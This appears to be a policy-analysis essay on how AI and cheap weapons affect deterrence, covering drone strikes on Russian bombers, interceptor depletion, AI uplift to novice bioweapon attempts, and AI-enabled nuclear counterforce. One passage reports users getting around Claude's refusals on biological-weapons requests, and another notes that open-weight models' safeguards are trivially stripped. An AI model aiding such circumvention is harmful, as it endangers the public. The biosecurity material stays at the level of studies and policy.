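Ukraine immediately claimed responsibility for striking the bombers, so Russia did not need to investigate. On the night of 5–6 June, Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, and called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But it had launched 472 drones on the night before Ukraine struck the bombers. The later attack used more missiles, so Russia may have increased its bombing in retaliation, but it was already inflicting most of the punishment. In the revised condition, both q and q₀ were close to 1 for conventional bombing.

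Nuclear retaliation would have been an enormous additional punishment. Russia's published doctrine, revised in 2024, allows nuclear use after an attack on important military sites if the attack would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. Losing some bombers did not disrupt that response, because Russia carries most of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. Ukraine evidently judged the chance of a nuclear response low enough to accept.

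*Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) discusses how a nuclear power can draw the line between conventional and nuclear war, either by the means an attacker uses or by the effects of the attack. Small drones with conventional explosives fall well short of a line based on means, but even a $2,000 drone could cross a line based on effects if it helped to destroy nuclear forces. A country planning such an attack has to guess which line its enemy uses. The guess matters more with cheap weapons because they can have effects that once required a large missile force.

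The strike shows that nuclear weapons do not always deter a conventional attack, even on aircraft that can carry them. It is much weaker evidence about peacetime, when an attacker would have more to lose and would not already be under bombardment by its target. Russia's arsenal may still have deterred other actions, such as direct NATO intervention.

In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, Park (2026) cites three conflicts in 2025 as evidence of a lower threshold for conventional war involving nuclear-armed states: the war in Ukraine, Israel's war with Iran, and the fighting between India and Pakistan. These cases are worrying, but wars that happened cannot show how many others deterrence prevented.

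After the strike, protecting aircraft better looked more useful than issuing another threat. Prashant Mohan, a retired Indian air vice marshal, argues in Indian Defense News' *Cheap To Fight, Hard To Win* (2026) that hardened shelters, dispersal and decoys are important again after years of neglect. A shelter can reduce what an attacker gains even if the attacker doesn't believe the owner will retaliate.

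Drones may give countries without nuclear weapons a way to deter attack. Small Wars Journal's *Why There Might Be No Nuclear Plenty* (2026) argues that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East show drones' growing potential for deterrence by punishment, with fewer political drawbacks than nuclear weapons. If so, cheap drones might reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. But drones cannot destroy a country in an afternoon, so they are a weak substitute for nuclear weapons when a government fears invasion by a much stronger neighbour.

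### When the defender runs short

A defender that ignores a cheap attack today may respond violently to the same kind of attack after months of losses. *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics* (Dar, 2026) explains this change with what it calls the Escalation Cost Curve. Repeated attacks with cheap weapons use up the defender's interceptors and strain its budget, even when most of the attacks fail. Once the defender uses interceptors faster than its factories can replace them, it has to accept more risk or escalate.

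Dar's argument suggests a simple estimate of how long a defender has:

days left = (stock − reserve) / (interceptors used per day − interceptors made per day)

Suppose a defender has 1,000 interceptors and wants to keep 200 in reserve. If it fires 12 a day and makes two, it reaches the reserve after 80 days. If attacks double and it has to fire 24 a day, it reaches the reserve after about 36 days. If guns and interceptor drones take over ten of the original 12 daily shots, the defender makes as many interceptors as it fires, so a shrinking stock no longer pushes it to escalate.

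An attacker that relies on many small attacks may assume that r will stay low because the victim ignored the first 50 raids, even as the victim's shrinking stock makes it steadily more willing to strike the launch sites. Neither side can see the other's limit clearly because governments keep the size of their stocks secret.

Dar applies the framework to Ukraine, Iran's strategy in the Middle East and recent crises between India and Pakistan. He designed it mainly for long conventional wars and accepts that adaptation, support from allies and the value of the target can weaken the link between cost and escalation. He expects the cost advantage to change as countermeasures improve, and does not think expensive weapons are obsolete.

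Dar says that military spending above 10% of GDP, if sustained, typically leads to long-term economic instability, but that the breaking point depends on a country's industry and on whether its survival is at stake. These qualifications make his framework hard to test. Ukraine spent about a third of its GDP on its military in 2024 and kept fighting with foreign help. Its strike on the bombers fits his account, because destroying a bomber on the ground saves the interceptors needed to stop its missiles later. But Ukraine had many other reasons to attack aircraft that were bombing its cities.

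The 2026 American war with Iran fits the first part of the argument better. The United States used roughly half of its Patriot interceptors in 39 days, far faster than it could replace them. To support the rest of the argument, Dar would need evidence that the shortage changed American decisions about whether to escalate or stop.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the weakest fit for the gradual exhaustion that Dar describes. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states that involved airstrikes, drones, cyberattacks and naval manoeuvres. The main exchange lasted four days, which left little time for defences to wear down. India had also begun with airstrikes, in response to the killings in Kashmir, before any drone campaign could have drained its defences.

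## Can small groups now afford mass destruction?

Small groups could already afford to kill thousands of people before AI. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda $400,000 to $500,000. They killed nearly 3,000 people, which works out at less than $170 per death. Al-Qaeda spent so little because it hijacked aircraft that airlines had paid for.

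No small group has killed on the scale of a nuclear bomb or a pandemic. Biological weapons are the main worry because they need no enriched uranium, so a group's main obstacle may be a lack of expertise. In the best trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices little or no help in completing laboratory work. Later models give better advice, but researchers do not appear to have published a comparable laboratory trial of them.

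### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government, according to Bleek in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*. The cult had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and reported assets of hundreds of millions of dollars. Its attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A month later, two men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with an ordinary truck bomb.

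People who argue that AI removes the expertise barrier point to Aum Shinrikyo's mistakes. The cult's anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines, and the sarin it released in Tokyo was impure. More money would not have corrected errors that its scientists failed to recognise, but a competent adviser might have. If AI can give such advice, a group as rich as Aum might succeed, and a poorer group might think an attack worth trying.

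Research on the Aum Shinrikyo cult supports part of this argument. According to NTI, a nuclear and biological security organisation, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig led a study based on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the difficulties the cult had in making its weapons. When the study first came out, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his conclusion that chemical weapons were the more accessible option for terrorists. AI can provide a recipe more easily than hands-on skill.

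The cult was also badly run. Its leaders were paranoid, and they interrupted their main projects to pursue the Ebola virus and a laser weapon. Its scientists ate poorly, slept little and regularly took LSD. Better technical advice would not have fixed these problems, and leaders who ignored their own scientists might have ignored a chatbot too. But Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult, and a group that keeps trying has more chances to find its mistakes.

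Moderate help from AI with every step of an attack can raise the chance of success more than a lot of help with one step. Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The overall chance of success is then 0.24%. If AI raises the chance at one step to 90%, the overall chance triples to about 0.7%. If it raises the chance at every step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 7.8%, 32 times the original. Correcting one kind of mistake would therefore have helped Aum much less than moderate help with everything.

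### What novices managed in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models seemed to be capable advisers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But answering an expert's question is a different task from helping a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the second task with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The others could use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without instructors on five laboratory tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus does not cause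 disease.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

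So few people finished that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters also overestimated completion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 60 superforecasters and biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

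Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners learn some laboratory skills better by watching. The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and join them. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work itself. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

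Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If correct advice had raised the success rate of all 60 people who requested materials to 41%, the rate among the 29 who worked out the right approach, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may have been more capable than the rest.

Researchers also disagree about how much practice a beginner needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish basic laboratory skills, which people can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. The low completion rate in the trial is evidence against this claim, but participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four working weeks, and a determined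 group could practise for years.

AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers.

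Trained users, whom Hong and colleagues did not study, may be the more immediate danger. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, CBS News reported. Some of them got around the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. But researchers also do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not prove a hostile purpose.

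A newer trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), adds little evidence. Reflection, an American AI company, asked a small number of novices to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon, and compared the help they got from its own model with that from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It concluded that neither gave them material help, but one outlier had a large effect on the results and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

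### What the developers concluded

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known, potentially catastrophic weapons, according to the summary *CB Threat Models*. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic rewrote it in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet.

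In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it also treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In Anthropic's November tests of Mythos 5.2, expert teams used the model to plan work with viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If the teams took 16 hours, the limit that participants mentioned, Mythos 5.2 cut their research time by a factor of about 7.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved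 time on plans that the graders did not expect to work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the CB-2 threshold.

Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is a weaker claim than that novices had succeeded, and it is also hard for outsiders to check. In a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed to Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive tests.

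Safeguards can keep some of this help from the public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general-access model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos. But anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. Steph Guerra, whose team tested several, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that they were comparable to the leading models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

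### Why there is still no price

None of these studies measured the total cost of an attack, its chance of success or the damage it would do, so they cannot show how much destruction costs. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, so participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain anything dangerous or hide from the police. The tasks also stopped well short of an attack.

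Suppose a group spends $1 million on one attempt with a 1% chance of success. If success would kill 100 people, the expected cost is $1 million per death. If it would kill 100,000, the expected cost is $1,000 per death. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, those figures fall to about $714,000 and $714. AI's effect is much smaller than that of the uncertainty about the damage, which changes the cost per death by a factor of 1,000.

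Even $714 is more than four times what al-Qaeda spent per death in 2001. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible for its money may do better with hijackings or bombs. The danger comes from a group that wants to kill 100,000 people and has no other way to do it. Such a group will care less about the cost per death than about whether it can afford the attempt.

### Deterring a group with no territory

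A small group may have no cities, army or economy for the victim to hit in retaliation. Members who expect to die in the attack will not fear prison, and those who see death as martyrdom may welcome it, so a more certain punishment could make the attack more attractive to them.

Most groups also depend on people who want to live. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins of RAND argued in 2002 that a terrorist organisation is a system of leaders, financiers, suppliers and recruits, many of whom have something to lose. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva later argued that states can deter even highly motivated groups by threatening their political aims. A separatist movement, for example, might stay out of a global campaign if it would lose its chance of self-government by joining. It would also have reason not to spread a contagious disease that could kill its own supporters. Neither consideration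 would restrain a cult that wants the world to end.

States that help terrorists are easier to punish than the terrorists themselves. In 1999, after years of UN sanctions, Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Taliban refused to surrender Osama bin Laden, and an American-led war drove them from power within months. Their defeat may have warned other governments, but the threat of war had not prevented the attacks. Pressure on sponsors will also matter less if AI lets a group carry out an attack without help from a government's scientists.

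Cutting off information and materials works better against a lone attacker than against a state, which can usually get round such obstacles and has to be deterred, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). For groups in between, much depends on the police. The Aum cult killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, and later that year Japanese police found traces of sarin near its compound. They were planning a raid when the cult attacked Tokyo. The police were wary of acting against a religious organisation, but they could have stopped the cult with the evidence they already had.

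In the other known attempt at an anthrax attack outside a government programme's control, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI took until 2008 to name its suspect, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the danger came from an insider who already had the training, the equipment and the anthrax. Vetting laboratory staff and keeping track of dangerous germs would do more against such a person than restricting a chatbot. Investigators have improved their methods since then but are still not fully ready to identify the source of the next attack, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

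### Defences that work whoever attacks

Guerra's team at RAND recommends obstacles along the whole path to an attack: controls on information, controls on materials, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response that includes tracing the attacker. Someone who gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. If four independent obstacles each stop half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 gets through.

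Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and verify who the customer is. The United States introduced new rules on such orders in autumn 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a Science headline listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Screening is biology's closest equivalent to controls on uranium, because it targets something an attacker may have to buy. But even if nine in ten companies screen their orders, an attacker needs to find only one that doesn't. Screening also doesn't stop anyone from stealing germs or collecting them from nature.

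Early detection limits the harm from an attack that succeeds. If the number of infections doubles every five days, a government that discovers an outbreak 25 days sooner faces about 3% as many cases. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for unfamiliar genetic material. But detection doesn't help much unless a response is ready. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Even if the next vaccine took only 100 days, an outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold if nothing else slowed it. Masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation would have to slow the spread until the vaccine arrived.

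AI can speed up some of this work. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to support research on vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Vaccines and detection can work regardless of what the attacker wants or fears. They may not deter a group like Aum, which kept trying after every failure, but they can still save the people it attacks. They also protect against natural epidemics, so the spending is useful even if no attack comes.

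### From Condon's candy store to Bostrom's urn

In 1946 the physicist Edward Condon warned that a saboteur could hide an atomic bomb in a candy store. Because any house near a target might contain a bomb, he wrote, a safe target would need a cleared zone at least a mile in radius, which is more than three square miles around every factory or government office. Time reported that Condon thought the United States would have to become a tighter police state than any in history to guard against such sabotage.

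The police state proved unnecessary because governments could watch a small number of mines, enrichment plants and reactors instead of every house. Condon's dilemma would return if people could make a weapon as destructive as an atomic bomb from common materials.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that technology could enable small groups to cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, he imagines an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world develops much stronger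 preventive policing and global governance. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom sketches an extreme form of preventive policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials when somebody appears to be making a weapon. He acknowledges that a government could abuse such a system. He presents it to show what safety might require if the hypothesis is true.

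Whether Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true remains an open question. He claims only that nobody should be confident it is false. The evidence so far falls well short of showing that anyone can make a biological weapon at home, though it comes mostly from studies of older AI models and novices.

Mass surveillance would also be an unreliable way to find attackers. If one person in a million were planning such an attack, that would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. A system that classified 99.9% of people correctly would catch all but eight of them, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. Only one suspect in a thousand would be planning an attack, and any of the eight people the system missed could still carry one out.

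The surveillance might do more harm than the attacks. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign rivals to show its subjects a better way to live. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but added a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. The surveillance would be worthwhile only if devastation were more than 1.25 times as bad as tyranny. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people disagree about which outcome is worse.

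Ben Garfinkel, who worked with Allan Dafoe on modelling the balance between attack and defence, has argued that surveillance need not reveal so much. A sniffer dog can find explosives in a suitcase without exposing anything else inside it. Similarly, a company can screen DNA for dangerous sequences without monitoring the rest of a customer's life. Such methods work only if the weapon has a recognisable ingredient or leaves a trace.

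Others would put the effort into protection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence, including ones for better indoor air and faster vaccines. Bostrom also supports developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. This approach avoids most of the danger of tyranny, but the defence must be ready before the weapon, and some weapons may have no affordable defence.

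## Could AI make it affordable to disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons already do damage cheaply. The worry is that AI will make them cheaper to find and shoot down, whereas with drones, software and germs the worry is that AI makes damage cheaper. A country that could do both might attempt a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them, and then intercept the few that survived. The opponent would lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Cheaper defence could therefore weaken deterrence.

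In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how AI could make it affordable to disarm a nuclear power. He thinks AI-assisted research and manufacturing could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. He lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together, and argues that they have been too expensive rather than physically impossible.

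### Six requirements

Several nuclear powers may launch on warning, meaning they would fire their missiles when satellites and radar indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. An attacker would have to find the weapons and also prevent their launch.

| Requirement | What exists or is well understood | What Pimpale expects AI to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Submarine missiles that could fly 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes | Hacking that delays or confuses the warning |
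| Destroy every missile submarine | Radar satellites that can detect some submarines' wakes | Dense satellite networks, and underwater drones that follow each submarine |
| Destroy every mobile launcher | Radar satellites that can image moving lorries | Continuous coverage and faster image analysis |
| Destroy every silo | Accurate missiles and known silo positions | Guidance accurate to within metres |
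| Intercept surviving missiles | 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit | Cheap interceptors in large numbers, on the ground and in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Warheads whose fallout would kill millions | Much smaller warheads |

The evidence is strongest for silos and launch on warning. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer companion piece by Pimpale, draws on a 2006 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They counted 799 targets in Russia, which would take 2,890 warheads to destroy, and expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to decide on a response. Missiles from nearby submarines could arrive sooner. Pimpale thinks this part of the plan depends least on AI. He thinks the greatest difficulty would be coordinating submarines, bombers and land-based missiles for months without anyone noticing.

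Finding submarines is much more speculative. During the Cold War the US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines with underwater microphones, partly because they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. Modern submarines are quieter, and a retired naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that the United States could not be confident of finding even China's, which experts consider noisier than Russia's.

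Pimpale would combine several ways of detecting submarines because each has a physical limit. Radar satellites look for wakes, which are fainter when a submarine moves slowly and deep. Lasers can reach about 200 metres down, but not through cloud or sea ice. A submarine's magnetic signal falls to an eighth of its strength when the distance doubles. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build the whole detection network in two to four years, but no country has shown that the combination would work.

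Mobile launchers, lorries that each carry one missile, are easier to find. The United States does not use them for intercontinental missiles, but Russia and China do. In peacetime both countries keep them in garrisons, which an attacker can locate in advance. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new tracking network in 2028.

Once alerted, a nuclear power could hide its launchers within months by covering remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh, which blocks radar, and cloth, which blocks cameras. Satellites that detect exhaust gas might still find a launcher inside, but the owner could then seal the tunnel. Pimpale observes that the result would resemble the fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. The launchers might survive, but they would no longer be a cheap way to protect missiles.

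The case for smaller warheads rests partly on a forecast about missile accuracy. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions on American silos would kill 2.2 to 14.9 million people through fallout. If a missile landed within 10 to 15 metres of a silo, a 0.3-kiloton warhead would be enough to destroy it, and Pimpale puts the total deaths from a strike with such warheads in the tens of thousands. Some short- and medium-range missiles are already accurate to about 50 metres, but in 2017 Lieber and Press knew of no intercontinental missile that was.

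### Would the hardware really cost a tenth as much?

The tenfold fall is a projection based on how aerospace companies spend their money. Pimpale examined the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales take 21% to 22%. Nearly all of this is desk work that AI might do. The other 31% to 51% pays for building and launching rockets.

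If all the desk work became free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, building and launching would also have to become 68% to 80% cheaper. Cheaper components could provide some of that saving. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The rest of the price mainly covers design and testing, and is split among few customers. But Pimpale accepts that mass production also relies on know-how that factory workers have never written down, and AI may not help much with that.

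His main example is missile defence. He supposes that a missile costs $1 million and that AI cuts the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

In the companion piece, Pimpale expects the cost of an American ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million, its price in 2011, to about $3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for about a quarter of the current price, so AI would account for only a factor of six of that reduction. Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. With the silo included, the cost falls from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of less than four. If ten interceptors could share one silo, each would cost about $5 million, including its share of the silo.

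The United States would need many more interceptors than the 44 it has. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it would have a 96% chance of stopping that warhead, but it could target only 11 warheads, and a single submarine can carry dozens. Even with only 11 incoming, there would be a 37% chance that at least one got through.

Pimpale would add about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The idea revives Brilliant Pebbles, an American project that ended in 1993. He estimates the cost at roughly $20 billion, assuming that each interceptor weighs a tonne and costs $100,000, and that launch costs fall from $1,600 per kilogram to $100. The table shows the savings from cheaper interceptors and cheaper launches separately. It assumes an interceptor would cost $1.2 million without AI, about the middle of the range he derives from estimates for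 Brilliant Pebbles.

| What gets cheaper | Launch | Interceptors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $160 billion | $120 billion | $280 billion |
| Interceptors only | $160 billion | $10 billion | $170 billion |
| Launch only | $10 billion | $120 billion | $130 billion |
| Both | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

The lower launch price depends on reusable rockets rather than AI. Without cheaper launches, a twelvefold fall in the price of an interceptor would reduce the total cost by only about 40%. The total also leaves out sensors, testing and replacements for interceptors that fall out of orbit.

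Even the $20 billion system does badly against a submarine. Interceptors circle the Earth, so few of them are near any one launch. By Pimpale's rule of thumb, stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten from the same place in quick succession takes 100,000. Preparing for an eleventh would take another 10,000, which would cost $2 billion at $200,000 each, including launch. If the extra missile costs $100 million, the cost-exchange ratio is 20. A submarine may carry 20 missiles and fire one a minute, so by the same rule the whole system would stop only half of them. The rule is rough, because fresh interceptors come into range as they orbit.

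### Why retaliation may remain possible

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they expect nuclear deterrence to survive gradual progress in AI. They argued that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The defender could jam the attacker's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads.

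Pimpale and Winter-Levy both cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale grants that Stefanick may be right but thinks AI could put one country many years ahead of another.

The number of targets makes near-perfect success hard. Suppose a country has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. It also couldn't rehearse the attack on the real targets, so it would have to trust its own estimate of those chances.

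Missile defence is meant to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A tenfold saving would cut the annual cost from $175 billion to $17.5 billion, which the United States could afford. The system still couldn't stop Russia's full arsenal, but in Pimpale's scenario it would face only a few dozen missiles.

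Destroying the opponent's government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly keeps a Cold War system, Perimeter, that can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. A country whose missiles could no longer reach their target might also smuggle a nuclear device there, much as Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian bomber bases in 2025.

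How much retaliation an attacker would accept is a political question. If a country has 300 warheads and its attacker stops 90% of them, 30 still get through. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists regard that as a catastrophe that makes stopping the other 270 almost irrelevant. But the US government has long held that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. If leaders think this way, AI could make them bolder long before it could disarm an opponent.

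Even a government that could disarm its rival might not try. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to start another war. Smaller warheads would weaken the humanitarian objection to an attack but not these political ones.

### What happens if both sides' costs fall

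AI can also make missiles, warheads and decoys cheaper for the country that wants to keep its ability to retaliate. The defender in the cost-exchange ratio is the side that buys the interceptors, which here is the country planning the first strike. The next table calls that country the leader and starts from Pimpale's hypothetical prices.

| Change | Leader's interceptor | Rival's missile | Ratio |
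|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| Both prices fall tenfold | $1 million | $100,000 | 10 |
| Leader's price falls tenfold, rival's threefold | $1 million | $333,000 | 3 |
| Only the leader's price falls tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Only the leader's price falls a hundredfold | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |

If both prices fall tenfold, the ratio stays at 10 and the leader gains nothing. To pass Nitze's test that a defence must be cost-effective at the margin, the leader needs a ratio below 1. From these starting prices, its costs would have to fall by a factor more than ten times as large as its rival's. The argument therefore depends on AI cutting the leader's costs much more than its rival's, not on AI making hardware cheaper in general.

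A lead of a few months would not create such a gap. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months and is unsure which country will be ahead in the 2030s.

Suppose costs fall tenfold over ten years in both countries, and the rival is seven months behind. At any time, the rival would pay about $1.14 for hardware that costs the leader $1. Even if the tenfold fall took a single year, a seven-month lead would make the leader's hardware at most 3.8 times cheaper, and the ratio would be 2.6. Pimpale expects the lead to grow, because better AI can help build its successor and governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies.

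The rival also has cheap options that need no AI, such as decoys. Suppose the leader's interceptors cost $1 million each and the rival adds ten decoys at $10,000 each. If the interceptors can't tell the decoys from warheads, the leader spends $10 million to stop the decoys, 100 times what they cost the rival. Pimpale suggests that interceptors in orbit could hit a missile before it releases its decoys, or that lasers could give each object a small push, which would deflect a light decoy but not a heavy warhead.

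### How fear of a gap could start a war

Countries may react to a gap before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors. Pimpale expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and target their rivals' AI and chip industries. They would face few limits. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and that both countries and China are upgrading their nuclear forces.

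Slow procurement is a reason to start preparing early. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If a rival could build a submarine-tracking network in two to four years, a replacement submarine that took 11 years would arrive seven to nine years too late. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, though they acknowledge that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

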